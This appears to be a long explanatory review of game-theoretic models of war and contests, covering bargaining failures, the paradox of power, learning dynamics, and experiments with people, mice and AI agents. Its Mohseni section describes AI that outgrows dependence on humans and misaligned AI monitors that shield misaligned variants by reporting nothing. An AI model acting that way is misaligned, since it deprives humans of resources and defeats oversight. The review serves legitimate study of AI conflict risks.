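Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 100. The first side would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. The first side expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives the first side between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than they would expect to be from fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two costs. Raising either side's cost widens the range, so agents that can bargain should find it easier to agree when fighting costs more.

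Costly fights are hard to explain when both sides would prefer a deal. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that rational states will nearly always have some settlement that both prefer to a costly and risky war, and that essentially only two things can keep them from reaching it: private information that a side has a reason to misrepresent, and the inability to make a binding promise.

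Private information can lead to war. Suppose a fight would cost the second side either 10 or 30, and only the second side knows which. It will accept any share of at least 30 if its cost is 10, and any share of at least 10 if its cost is 30. The first side can demand 70, which the second side will always accept. If the first side demands 90, it gets 90 when the second side's cost is 30, but when the cost is 10 there is a war, which is worth 50 to the first side. If the first side thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the cost is 30, demanding 90 is worth 78 on average, so it demands 90. Three times in ten, this leads to a war that the two sides would have avoided if both had known the second side's cost. The second side can't prevent the war by saying that its cost is 10, because it would say the same if its cost were 30.

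A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides are fully informed. Suppose a prize is worth 100 in each of three years, a war decides who gets it for all remaining years, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The first side would win with probability 0.6 this year, but with probability 0.1 from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to it. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 this year. After that, the second side could expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from a war over the remaining 200, so it would leave the first side no more than 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130, and the first side attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave the first side 180 over the three years, but the second side would break it as soon as it was strong enough. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power like this one.

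A prize that cannot be divided raises the same difficulty. Powell argues that a bargaining range still exists in this case, though Fearon suggested there may be none. For example, the two sides could draw lots, with a 60 percent chance for the first side. The draw is worth 60 to the first side and 40 to the second, which is more than either expects from war. But if the first side loses the draw, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 50 to it. The deal therefore works only if the first side can bind itself to the result beforehand.

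### When peace costs more than war

*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, adds the cost of peace to the reasons rational sides might fight, but gives it only as a heading. An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how it can work. In it, 108 students played in pairs. Each pair first bought weapons, then decided whether to share a prize of 100 points per round in proportion to their weapons or to fight for all of it. A match lasted four rounds on average. Pairs that shared had to pay for their weapons again every round, while pairs that fought paid only once, because the winner kept the prize for the rest of the match. In one version, fighting destroyed 10 points of the prize per round for every weapon the pair had bought.

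If both players bought one weapon at 10 points, sharing was worth 4 × (50 − 10) = 160 to each and fighting 4 × 40 − 10 = 150. At 30 points per weapon, sharing was worth 80 and fighting 130. The students' behavior was consistent with these payoffs. When the price rose from 10 to 30 points, they bought fewer weapons (2.0 on average instead of 3.0) but chose to fight more often (55 percent of the time instead of 37.5 percent).

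If peace requires both sides to stay armed, an experimenter who makes weapons expensive to discourage attacks could therefore get fewer weapons but more fights. The students' spending on weapons also doubled, from about 30 to 60 points a round, whereas model B predicts no change. The rules may have contributed to both changes. If a player finished a match with negative earnings, the program raised them to zero, so players who had spent heavily on weapons had less to fear from a defeat.

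The destruction caused by fighting mattered more than the price of weapons. When a fight destroyed 10 points regardless of how many weapons the players had bought, they chose to fight 72.4 percent of the time at the low price, and tripling the price made no clear difference.

### Why greater ability may not be enough

Very capable AI systems might seem able to escape Fearon's two problems. They could show each other copies of themselves for inspection, or jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their agreement. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this might not keep the peace. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.)

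Part of the argument is that a system may fall behind its rivals if it pauses to make itself easier to inspect. Systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine one another's inner workings or design trustworthy successors. Even much later, running expensive simulations of a very complex system might be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight.

Commitments can also cause fights. In the example with a prize of 100, the first side might bind itself to accept no less than 65 while the second binds itself to accept no less than 45. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than war, but together they total 110, so the two sides fight. Being better at making binding promises does not help if each side commits before knowing what the other has done. Clifton adds that it could make matters worse, because a side whose threats are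 more credible has more reason to make them. Fallback rules for clashing commitments might reduce the danger.

An agent's preferences can also shrink the bargaining range. Suppose each side counts every point the other gains as half a point lost to itself. The range of 50 to 70 then narrows to about 57 to 63, because each side now sees the other's losses from war as a partial benefit. If each side disliked the other's gains as much as it liked its own, the range would disappear. Clifton suggests that training could produce such spite if it selects agents for doing better than their opponents instead of for doing well.

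These arguments show that ability alone does not rule out damaging conflict, but they do not establish how often it would occur. The argument about timing depends on the order in which agents acquire abilities, which might turn out to be favourable. Even if it does, the problem of clashing commitments would remain.

### Language models in a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each side might attack mainly because it fears that the other will. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested four language models in a simple version. In each period, two agents running on the same model each chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a peaceful agent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. If nobody attacked, the game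 stopped after ten periods, but the agents did not know how many periods there would be.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them post public messages. Each model played 20 games in each version, for a total of 320 games across all models and versions. The table shows the percentage of games in which at least one agent attacked.

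| Model | Two agents | Third agent added | Known end | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war by 16.3 percentage points. If each agent had attacked as readily as in the two-agent game, the share would still have risen by about 6 points, to about 71 percent, because a single attack is enough for a war and three agents have more chances to attack than two. The rest of the increase seems to come from the models becoming more willing to attack, as Chupilkin argues. Nearly half of the total increase comes from Sonnet, which had never attacked with only two agents.

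Telling the agents when the game would end led to war every time, usually in the first period. Textbook game theory predicts this. Restraint is pointless in the last period because there is no future left to protect, so it is pointless in the period before that, and so on back to the start. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking. They may have worked it out from the rules, but it also appears in many texts.

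The effect of messages is harder to explain. Chupilkin attributes it to signalling and trust, and some agents used messages inventively. One running on GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack a round in advance. But the whole reduction in wars came in the first period, where they fell from 51 to 33, and agents could not read each other's messages until the second. The agents may have held back because they expected to talk later, or they may have reacted to the different wording of the prompt.

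The game also gave agents no way to divide anything, so they could not have reached a deal inside a bargaining range. Because the prompt contained no numbers, nobody can calculate how much an agent lost by attacking. The results show that the models respond to the number of players and to knowing when the game ends, but not how they would respond if that loss changed.

### How people stopped fighting

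People in the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues also played a fixed number of rounds, yet 13 of the 38 pairs who stayed together throughout made a lasting peace. These pairs spent nothing on fighting from the fourth round on, though some broke the peace at the very end. The comparison with the language models is loose, because one attack ended the models' game for good, while people could fight first and make peace later.

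Five of the peaceful pairs were at peace from the first round, and the other eight got there after some fighting. In each of those eight, one player first spent nothing on fighting and so was certain to lose that round if the other fought. Peace followed in 44 percent of cases when the winner then took relatively little of the loser's output, compared with 6 percent when the winner took more. The players could not make binding promises, but this restraint gave them evidence that talk alone could not.

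The other 25 pairs fought almost as hard as players who met a new opponent every round. The players with changing opponents spent 63 percent of their resources on fighting on average, compared with the 50 percent the model predicts, and their spending rose from 52 percent in the first round to about 72 percent in the tenth. Players who had been the weaker side in one round raised their spending in the next, but those who had been the stronger side did not lower theirs.

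Lacomba and colleagues also let losers destroy their own output before the winner could collect it. Losers often did so, although a loser who cares only about money gains nothing by it, so the threat should not affect a rational opponent. When losers could see the winner's demand before deciding, winners asked for 65 percent of the output instead of 98, and players who met new opponents spent 46 percent of their resources on fighting instead of 63. These players' earnings rose by about a quarter. When losers had to decide before seeing the demand, the share spent on fighting fell only to 57 percent, and earnings did not improve. Neither version led players with a fixed opponent to make peace more often.

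The threat worked because people were willing to lose money to punish a greedy winner. An agent trained only to collect apples would have no reason to burn its own harvest after a defeat, and an opponent that had learned this could take everything. A designer would have to build this retaliation into the agent's reward or the rules of the world to give it the same protection.

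## Unequal ability to produce, fight and plan

The two agents in models A and B are equally strong. If model A is changed so that one is stronger, whether that agent takes most of what both produce depends on what it is strong in. An agent with more effort available ends up no richer than its rival as long as the rival can match it in fighting. An agent ends up richer than its rival if it is better at fighting, but poorer if it is better at producing.

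### The paradox of power

Suppose agent 1 has 10 units of effort, agent 2 has 6, and each unit of production yields 1 for both. All output goes into one pool. One more unit of fighting raises agent 1's chance of winning the pool by m p₁p₂/f₁. It also shrinks the pool by 1, which costs agent 1 its share p₁ of that unit. Setting the gain equal to the loss and dividing by p₁ gives

f₁ = m p₂ × pool

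The same reasoning for agent 2 gives f₂ = m p₁ × pool. If one agent fought harder, these equations would give it the smaller chance of winning, which is impossible under the ratio form. Both must therefore fight equally hard, and each wins half of the time. With effort budgets R₁ and R₂, the pool is R₁ + R₂ − 2f, and

f = m(R₁ + R₂)/(2(1 + m))

With m = 1, each agent puts 4 units into fighting. Agent 1 has 6 units left for production and agent 2 has 2, so the pool is 8 and each expects 4. Without fighting, they would have 10 and 6.

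*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this result its name. The poorer side puts a larger share of its effort into fighting, here two thirds against the richer side's two fifths, and catches up. Hirshleifer uses the paradox to explain, among other things, why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

The paradox weakens when the poorer side runs out of effort. If agent 2 had only 2 units, it could not put the 3 units given by the formula into fighting. It would put in both units, and agent 1 would then do best by putting in about 2.9. In general, the poorer side reaches its limit when the richer side has at least 1 + 2/m times as much effort, which is 3 times as much if m is 1 and 1.5 times if m is 4.

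| Effort budgets | m | Fighting (rich, poor) | Income (rich, poor) | Rich-to-poor ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 1 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 1.7 to 1.0 |
| 10 and 2 | 1 | 2.9 and 2.0 | 4.2 and 2.9 | 5.0 to 1.4 |
| 10 and 6 | 4 | 6.4 and 6.0 | 2.0 and 1.6 | 1.7 to 1.3 |
| 10 and 2 | 4 | 3.3 and 2.0 | 5.9 and 0.8 | 5.0 to 7.2 |

High decisiveness favours the richer side only when the poorer side's budget is too small for the effort in the formula. Otherwise, both sides end up with the same income whatever m is. A higher m makes both sides want to fight more, so the poorer side reaches its limit sooner. Beyond that limit, a higher m also makes the richer side's lead in effort count for more. With budgets of 10 and 6, the richer side improves its relative position only if m is above about 5.

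In model B, the contest doesn't close the wealth gap. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* show that two sides fighting over a separate prize gain the same amount from it, however unequal their wealth, if the prize is worth at most four times what the poorer side owns. With V = 12 and m = 1, agents with budgets of 10 and 6 each spend 3 units and win 6 on average, and finish with 13 and 9. According to the notes, the model practically assumes this equality because it treats fighting skill as independent of wealth. If the richer side can buy better weapons, the paradox may disappear.

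### A test with people

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people. Players in pairs divided their resources between production and fighting over sixteen rounds, and the program split each pair's total output by the ratio form. According to Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, the 12 treatments varied how unequal the players' resources were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether players kept the same partner.

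The poorer side caught up only where the theory predicted it would. Players also fought more when m was 4. They fought slightly less than predicted, but their choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, in which hardly anyone fights. With fixed partners, their choices were further from the equilibrium, and the gap was larger by the sixteenth round than on average over the whole session. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people slowly learning to cooperate.

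This is a direct test of the formal prediction, and the theory did well. Its clearest failure was that poor players generally did not put everything into fighting when it predicted they would. Abbink notes that in this case any mistake can only lower the average amount put into fighting. Trained agents that take some actions at random will show the same shortfall, even if they have learned the right policy.

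The slight underspending is unusual. People in contests normally spend too much, as most did in the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues. The difference may be partly because Durham and colleagues divided the output in proportion to effort, so luck did not hide what a player's effort had earned.

### When one side produces more per unit of effort

Now let both agents have 10 units of effort, but let agent 2 produce four times as much with each unit of work, so that a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 4. A unit of fighting now takes 1 unit of output out of the pool if agent 1 makes it and 4 if agent 2 does. The two conditions become

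a₁f₁ = m p₂ × pool and a₂f₂ = m p₁ × pool

Dividing one by the other, and using the ratio form for p₂/p₁, gives

f₁/f₂ = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(1 + m))

With m = 1 this is the square root of 4, or 2, so the less productive agent puts twice as much into fighting as the other (8.3 units against 4.2) and takes two thirds of the output. The total output is 25, of which the less productive agent expects 16.7 and the more productive one 8.3. Without fighting, they would have had 10 and 40 respectively.

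A larger effort budget left the two agents equal, but an agent with a higher yield ends up with less than its rival. The more productive agent has a reason to keep working because each unit of effort it moves into fighting reduces its output by four units. Its rival loses little output by fighting and receives most of what the more productive agent makes. If one agent is more than about 5.8 times as productive as the other, the less productive agent stops working altogether.

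Safe storage removes most of this penalty. In model B, with a separate prize of 12 and m = 1, the less productive agent fights four times as hard as the other and wins 80 percent of the time. It still ends up with only 17.7, while the productive agent ends up with 40.5 because it keeps what it makes. An experimenter who trains a fast gatherer against a slow one should therefore expect the slow one to be more aggressive whether or not it can seize the other's harvest, but to end up richer only if it can. Durham and colleagues varied how much players had to spend, not how much each unit produced, so their experiment does not test this prediction.

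### When one side fights better

Fighting skill enters the models through the weight ψ. If ψ is 0.8, each unit of the better fighter's effort counts four times as much as its rival's. In model B with m = 1, both agents then spend

f = ψ(1 − ψ)V/a

on fighting. With V = 12 and a = 1 that is 3 units each when they are equally skilled and 1.9 when ψ is 0.8. The weaker fighter cuts back because another unit of effort is unlikely to change the result, and the stronger one can then afford to cut back too.

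The better fighter still gains in model A, but total fighting does not fall. With 10 units of effort each, a yield of 1 and ψ = 0.8, the better fighter spends 3.3 units on fighting and its rival spends 6.7. The total is 10, the same as between equals, and the better fighter takes two thirds of the output. The less aggressive agent may therefore be the more dangerous one, so an experimenter can't infer fighting skill from a count of attacks.

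Abbink describes an experiment by Carter and Anderton (2001) that used a version of Grossman and Kim's model and varied how effective attack was against defence. A defender first divided its resources between production and fortification. The attacker saw this choice and then divided its own resources between production and attack. Only the defender's output was at risk. The theory predicts no attacks when attacking is ineffective. Above a critical level of effectiveness, it predicts that the attacker will switch abruptly to putting everything into attack, and at still higher levels will again divide its resources between production and attack.

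Each pair played eight times at one of three levels of effectiveness, one from each range. More than half of all outcomes matched the prediction exactly, and more than two thirds did in the final rounds. Attackers chose the best reply 86 percent of the time, probably helped by moving second and already knowing the defender's choice. Defenders had the harder task of anticipating the attacker, and chose optimally 65 percent of the time. These results are some of the strongest laboratory evidence for a conflict model.

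Unequal strength can also make it harder to reach a deal. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), pairs bargained knowing they would fight if they failed to agree. More unequal pairs fought more often when the players made their own demands, but the balance of power made no difference when a mediator proposed the division. Equal and unequal pairs both have divisions that each player would prefer to fighting, but equal players can settle on half each, while unequal players have to guess how much of the advantage the stronger one will claim.

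### Larger networks in two games

Contest models have no term for planning ability because they assume that each side can find its best choice and carry it out. A trained agent has to learn to carry out even a simple plan, such as shooting a rival, and a small neural network may not be able to learn this.

Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack, where two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering, but in Wolfpack they cooperated more, hunting alone less often.

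The two games differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but it has to track and aim at a moving target to shoot. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but two agents hunting together have to find or wait for each other before the capture. A larger network helps with whichever behaviour depends more on the other agent. The payoffs alone can't explain the reversal, because both games are often prisoner's dilemmas when their choices are reduced to a two-by-two matrix.

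This finding doesn't test any prediction of the contest models, and it doesn't match model B with the ratio form even if bad aim is treated as raising the effort needed per hit. Total fighting effort in that model doesn't depend on the effort per hit, so agents with worse aim would shoot just as much and land fewer hits. In fact, agents with smaller networks shot less. Either Gathering is too unlike model B for the prediction to apply, or the agents with small networks never learned to attack well enough to benefit from shooting.

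The explanation is also untested, since Leibo and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. An experimenter could check it by giving agents a beam that aims itself. If large networks attack more because aiming is difficult, small networks should then attack about as much. Network size is also only loosely related to planning. A larger network can store a more complicated rule for choosing actions, but none of these agents works out future moves before acting.

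### Agents that attacked from strength

Language-model agents can reason about an attack before they make it, so they might choose their fights better. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini agents in a version of Sugarscape. Fifty agents started on a grid where they could move, stay put, reproduce or attack a neighbour. An agent with at least one unit of sugar more than its opponent always won the fight, killing the opponent and taking all its sugar. The agents knew their own sugar but couldn't see their neighbours', and the prompt did not include the rule that decided fights.

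The researchers reviewed 376,419 occasions when one agent stood next to another. They classed an attack as favourable if its expected gain was larger than the sugar in the best free cell in view, which was true 46 percent of the time. Agents attacked on 1.41 percent of the favourable occasions and 1.03 percent of the others. They won 58.5 percent of their fights.

Moroni and colleagues suggest that the agents estimated their neighbours' strength, perhaps from memories of earlier fights. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini attacks a little more often when its own store of sugar is large. The more sugar an agent has, the more likely it is to have more than its neighbour, so this would produce the same pattern without any judgement about the neighbour. Comparing how often agents with equal stores attack richer and poorer neighbours would separate the two explanations.

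The agents also attacked more often when they were much poorer than their neighbour than when they were slightly poorer. The rate was 1.5 percent for agents more than 100 units behind, who were certain to die if they attacked, compared with 0.8 percent for those slightly behind and 2.6 percent for those more than 100 units ahead. Agents close to starvation may have had little to lose, as in the theory of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, but they could not know how hopeless the attack was.

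These results go in the direction that rational conflict predicts, but attacks were much rarer. A fully informed agent that wanted sugar would have attacked on every favourable occasion, while these agents attacked on less than 2 percent of them. The results also do not test a contest success function, because stored sugar decided the fights and the agents could not choose how much effort to put into fighting. The prompt also told the agents that a larger difference between two agents' inherited "gene" numbers makes both more aggressive. That difference explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in attacks, so a sentence about aggression in a prompt does not always have much effect.

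### Learning who is stronger

Models A and B assume that each side knows how strong both are. *A normative theory of social conflict* (Shuvaev, Amelchenko and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and compares the resulting model with the behaviour of 134 mice. The researchers housed mice of equal weight in pairs, with a perforated partition between them, and removed the partition for ten minutes a day. Most mice attacked at first. After two or three fights, one mouse in most pairs kept attacking and the other only defended itself. The losers then met a new winner every day and kept losing, although the new pairs were no longer matched by weight.

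In the model, each animal chooses to attack or defend. If both defend, neither gains anything. If one attacks and the other defends, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses a small amount, α. If both attack, the stronger animal is more likely to win. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses a larger amount, A. The researchers varied α and how strongly a difference in strength decides a fight. In most of these cases, the best policy for an animal with full knowledge is to attack any opponent that is weaker or equally strong. Because that policy never changes, it can't explain why equally matched mice stop fighting.

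Shuvaev and colleagues therefore let each animal start with a rough estimate of both strengths and revise it after every fight by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. These revisions can end a conflict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a mouse thinks it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker one, and that the stronger one wins 80 percent of fights. After one defeat, it puts the probability that it is stronger at 20 percent, and after two at about 6 percent. Its estimated chance of winning the next fight falls from 50 to 32 and then to 24 percent. If A is 2 and α is 1.2, fighting back against an attacker is worth −0.5 at first, −1.04 after one defeat and −1.29 after two. Giving way is worth −1.2, so the mouse gives way after the second defeat.

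A mouse that has given up gets little new evidence about its strength, so two equally strong animals can end up in a lasting hierarchy because one had bad luck early on. The trained agents of Rachum and colleagues were also equally strong, and their ranks seemed to be an accident of training.

The mice's behaviour and brain activity best fitted a version of the model in which each animal also estimates what its opponent believes about both animals' strengths. The researchers fitted this formal model's parameters to the fights instead of deriving them beforehand. The model predicts which animal attacks and which gives way, but not how an agent divides its effort between fighting and work. It suggests that aggression between artificial agents should be highest when they have just met and don't know each other's strength, and should fall as they learn about each other. None of the experiments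 with language-model agents tests this hypothesis.

### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

A weaker party may be safe because the stronger one needs it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that humans can't count on this in their relations with AI. Mutualism here means that both sides are better off than they would be without each other. The argument has four premises:

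1. Mutualism lasts only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning that it gives enough weight to their welfare.
3. As AI capability grows, humans lose that leverage.
4. AI stays sufficiently aligned only as long as misaligned variants reliably face sanctions.

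The first three premises imply that, as capability grows, mutualism lasts only while the AI is aligned. Together with the fourth premise, they imply that it lasts only while sanctions work.

The first premise is a definition, and Mohseni derives the second from a bargaining model. An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only to keep their cooperation or to avoid harm. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without humans, and γ the loss humans could inflict if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of that output. Let x be the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI. An agreement that leaves them better off than that is possible only if

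x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose x is 0.25. If the AI could produce 60 percent of its output alone and humans could do it no harm, the right side is 0.4 and a deal is possible. If the AI could produce 95 percent alone and humans could destroy 10 percent, the right side is 0.15 and no deal is possible. Even when a deal is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power may give humans only enough to keep them working, which can be less than they had before.

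In this model, capability means productivity, measured as the AI's output per unit of resources. It does not appear in the inequality, so an AI could become a thousand times more productive and still have to share if it depended on humans as much as before. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is an assumption. Mohseni supports it by arguing that AI may come to do all human work while robots take over the supply chain for computing, and that as output grows, any fixed harm humans can do becomes a smaller fraction of it. Horses are a cautionary example, since their number in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

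Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't harm it, their welfare stays above its old level only if the AI cares enough about them. If α now stands for the weight the AI puts on human welfare, κ for its productivity and b for human welfare before AI, α must be at least κx/(κx + b). With the model's b of 0.63 and x = 0.25, the minimum is 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but in any units the minimum approaches 1 as κ grows with x fixed. This limit holds only if the AI's goals can always use more resources. If AI also made resources more useful to humans at the same pace, x would fall to 0.025 when κ reached 100, and the minimum would stay at 0.80.

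The fourth premise holds in the model if AI variants spread faster when they keep more resources. Suppose aligned variants give humans a quarter of their resources and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant 40 percent of the time and take half of what it has, it loses 20 percent on average, less than the aligned variants give away, so it spreads. If they catch it 60 percent of the time, it loses 30 percent and dies out. When the monitors come from the AI population, the misaligned ones report nothing, so a 60 percent catch rate among aligned monitors eliminates misaligned variants only while they make up less than a sixth of the population.

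Several things would defeat the argument or part of it:

- **Lasting dependence.** New tasks for humans might keep appearing. But dependence protects only people whom the AI can't replace with cheaper suppliers. If several groups sell it the same input, competition drives each group's share down to what it would get without a deal.
- **Harm that grows with AI output.** Humans would keep leverage if the loss they can inflict grew as fast as what the AI produces. Mohseni would not call this mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans.
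- **An AI that leaves humans alone.** If it never competes for land, energy or materials, humans keep what they had. Mutualism still ends, but humans are no worse off than before.
- **Binding law.** Property rights could protect humans, but someone has to enforce them. If the enforcer is another AI, its alignment matters instead.

The argument is a formal prediction that has not been tested against data. It also seems to conflict with the paradox of power. In model A with m = 1, an agent with 1 unit of effort facing one with 1,000 puts everything into fighting and ends up with about 31 units of output. But the model assumes that a unit of effort counts equally in a fight whichever agent spends it. If the rival's effort counts a thousand times as much, the weak agent ends up with about 1 unit, no more than it could have produced by working alone, and a larger gap in fighting ability leaves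 it with less.

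## Whether learning arrives at the predicted behaviour

With V = 12, a = 1 and m = 1, model B predicts that each agent spends 3 units on fighting in equilibrium. Learning agents adjust their effort as they learn, so the prediction holds for them only if these adjustments lead to the equilibrium.

### Replying to the last move

In best-response updating, an agent looks at its rival's current effort and switches to whatever would earn it the most against that effort. If the rival spends f and the agent spends x, one more unit of the agent's effort brings in 12f/(x + f)² and costs 1. Setting the two equal gives the best reply:

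x = √(12f) − f

Suppose agent 1 starts by spending 1 unit. Agent 2's best reply is √12 − 1, or about 2.46. Agent 1 replies to that with 2.97, and agent 2 replies with 2.9999. Near the equilibrium of 3, each reply's distance from equilibrium is about a twelfth of the square of the previous distance, so a few replies bring spending very close to 3.

Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, prove that two identical agents taking turns always approach the equilibrium this quickly when m is 1. If a rival spends nothing, an agent has no best reply, because half of any winning effort would win just as surely, so they assume that the agent spends some small fixed amount. Three or more identical agents also converge quickly when one randomly chosen agent moves at a time. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, extends the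 result to contests where each further unit of effort may cost more than the last.

The result for identical agents also applies to model A when m is 1. With R = 10 and a = 1, agent 1's payoff is its chance of winning, f₁/(f₁ + f₂), times a pool of 20 − f₁ − f₂. This multiplies out to 20f₁/(f₁ + f₂) − f₁, the payoff from a contest over a fixed prize of 20. The agents therefore adjust as they would in model B and end up at 20/4 = 5 units each.

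Agents can fail to converge to the equilibrium if they all move at once. Six identical agents competing for a prize of 12 should each put in 1.67 units of effort in equilibrium. If they all start at 1 and simultaneously switch to their best reply, each jumps to 2.75. Each then faces 13.7 units of effort from the others, which is more than the prize is worth, so they all stop fighting. With five or more identical agents who reply simultaneously, the agents overshoot by more each round, even when they start very close to the equilibrium.

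The overshooting depends on what the prize is worth to the agents. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that bid for shares of a resource such as network bandwidth, where each extra slice is worth less than the one before. In the simulations, 20 agents that all responded to each other's bids simultaneously reached the equilibrium in six to eight rounds. An agent in this game loses a great deal if its share shrinks towards zero, so it keeps bidding when the others bid high.

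### Unequal agents can go round in circles

Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100, and agent 2 produces nine times as much as agent 1 per unit of work. In equilibrium, agent 1 spends 9 units on fighting and agent 2 spends 1. The agents take turns replying to each other, and the smallest possible effort is 0.01. Agent 1 starts at 10, close to its equilibrium effort.

| Round | Agent 1 spends | Agent 2 replies with |
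|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

From round 4 on, the same three rounds repeat forever. Agent 1 spends about 6.1 units on average, a third less than the model predicts. Reporting only the average would hide that agent 1 keeps switching between heavy fighting and almost none.

In this kind of contest, agents that start near the equilibrium move away from it if one is more than about 5.8 times as productive as the other, and towards it if the ratio is smaller. Ghosh and Goldberg also give examples in which two unequal agents never settle. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) report in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that such failures are not confined to a few specially chosen starting points or costs.

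Elkind and colleagues also show how to avoid them. They point out that a real competitor rarely jumps straight to its best reply. A firm, for example, hires or fires researchers gradually, and its rivals can react in the meantime. In the continuous-time version of best-response updating, every agent moves smoothly towards its current best reply. They prove that the agents then reach the equilibrium, however unequal their costs. To do this, they add up how much each agent could gain by switching to its best reply at once, and show that this total keeps shrinking towards zero.

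They extend the result to agents that take small separate steps, and to a version of fictitious play in which each agent replies to the average of the others' past efforts. In the example above, if both agents move halfway to their best reply each time, they spiral in from 10 and 1 to 9 and 1. If trained agents keep cycling, an experimenter should therefore try a lower learning rate before deciding that the contest model is wrong.

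### Starting points and assumptions

A gradient learner raises its effort if slightly more effort would have increased its earnings, and lowers it otherwise. Like many learning programs, it never computes a best reply. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler and colleagues examine two such learners in a contest with m = 2, where each earns no more at the equilibrium than by staying out. They find a region around the equilibrium from which the learners always converge to it. For a prize of 12, the equilibrium is 6 units each, and the region contains every pair of efforts within a distance of 4 of that point. Two agents that both start at 4 are inside the region, while two that both start at 3 are just outside.

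Agents outside the region may still converge, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. For example, an agent that spends 0.5 units against a rival spending 6 would at first cut its effort further. When m is high and the agent is this far behind, one more unit of effort hardly improves its chance of winning.

Decisiveness may make learning harder more generally. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) measures how close a game is to one where a single function describes every agent's incentives, a property that helps learners converge. Tullock contests score much higher than all-pay auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays. An all-pay auction is the limit of the ratio form as m grows, so a learner in a very decisive contest is less likely to converge.

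The convergence proofs also depend on strong assumptions. Those of Elkind and colleagues require m to be at most 1. Each agent must know what it would earn from any effort, given how hard the others are fighting, and must ignore how its rivals will react to its next move. The prize and the agents' abilities must stay fixed, and the feedback the agents learn from must not be random. A trained agent in an apple world may meet none of these conditions exactly, so the proofs give a reason to expect it to reach the equilibrium in a simple contest but don't guarantee that it will.

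### The choice of algorithm

Two learning algorithms with the same rewards can end up behaving differently. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) had pairs of learning programs bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and in equilibrium both bid 0.90 or both bid 0.95. Each pair played 500,000 rounds, and each experiment was run 100 times.

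Exp3, a well-known learning algorithm, gives every possible bid a probability and shifts probability towards bids that have paid well. Two Exp3 programs quickly reached the equilibrium. Q-learning, also well known, estimates what each bid is worth in the long run and usually makes the bid with the highest estimate. Two identical Q-learners settled on lower bids when their estimates started at 100, which is more than any bid could earn. When the estimates started at zero and the rate of random exploration stayed fixed, they reached the equilibrium.

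Q-learners that started high bid closer to the equilibrium when they gave less weight to the future. If they never reduced their exploration, they kept returning to low bids without settling. A Q-learner playing against Exp3 reached the equilibrium, though more slowly than two Exp3 programs did.

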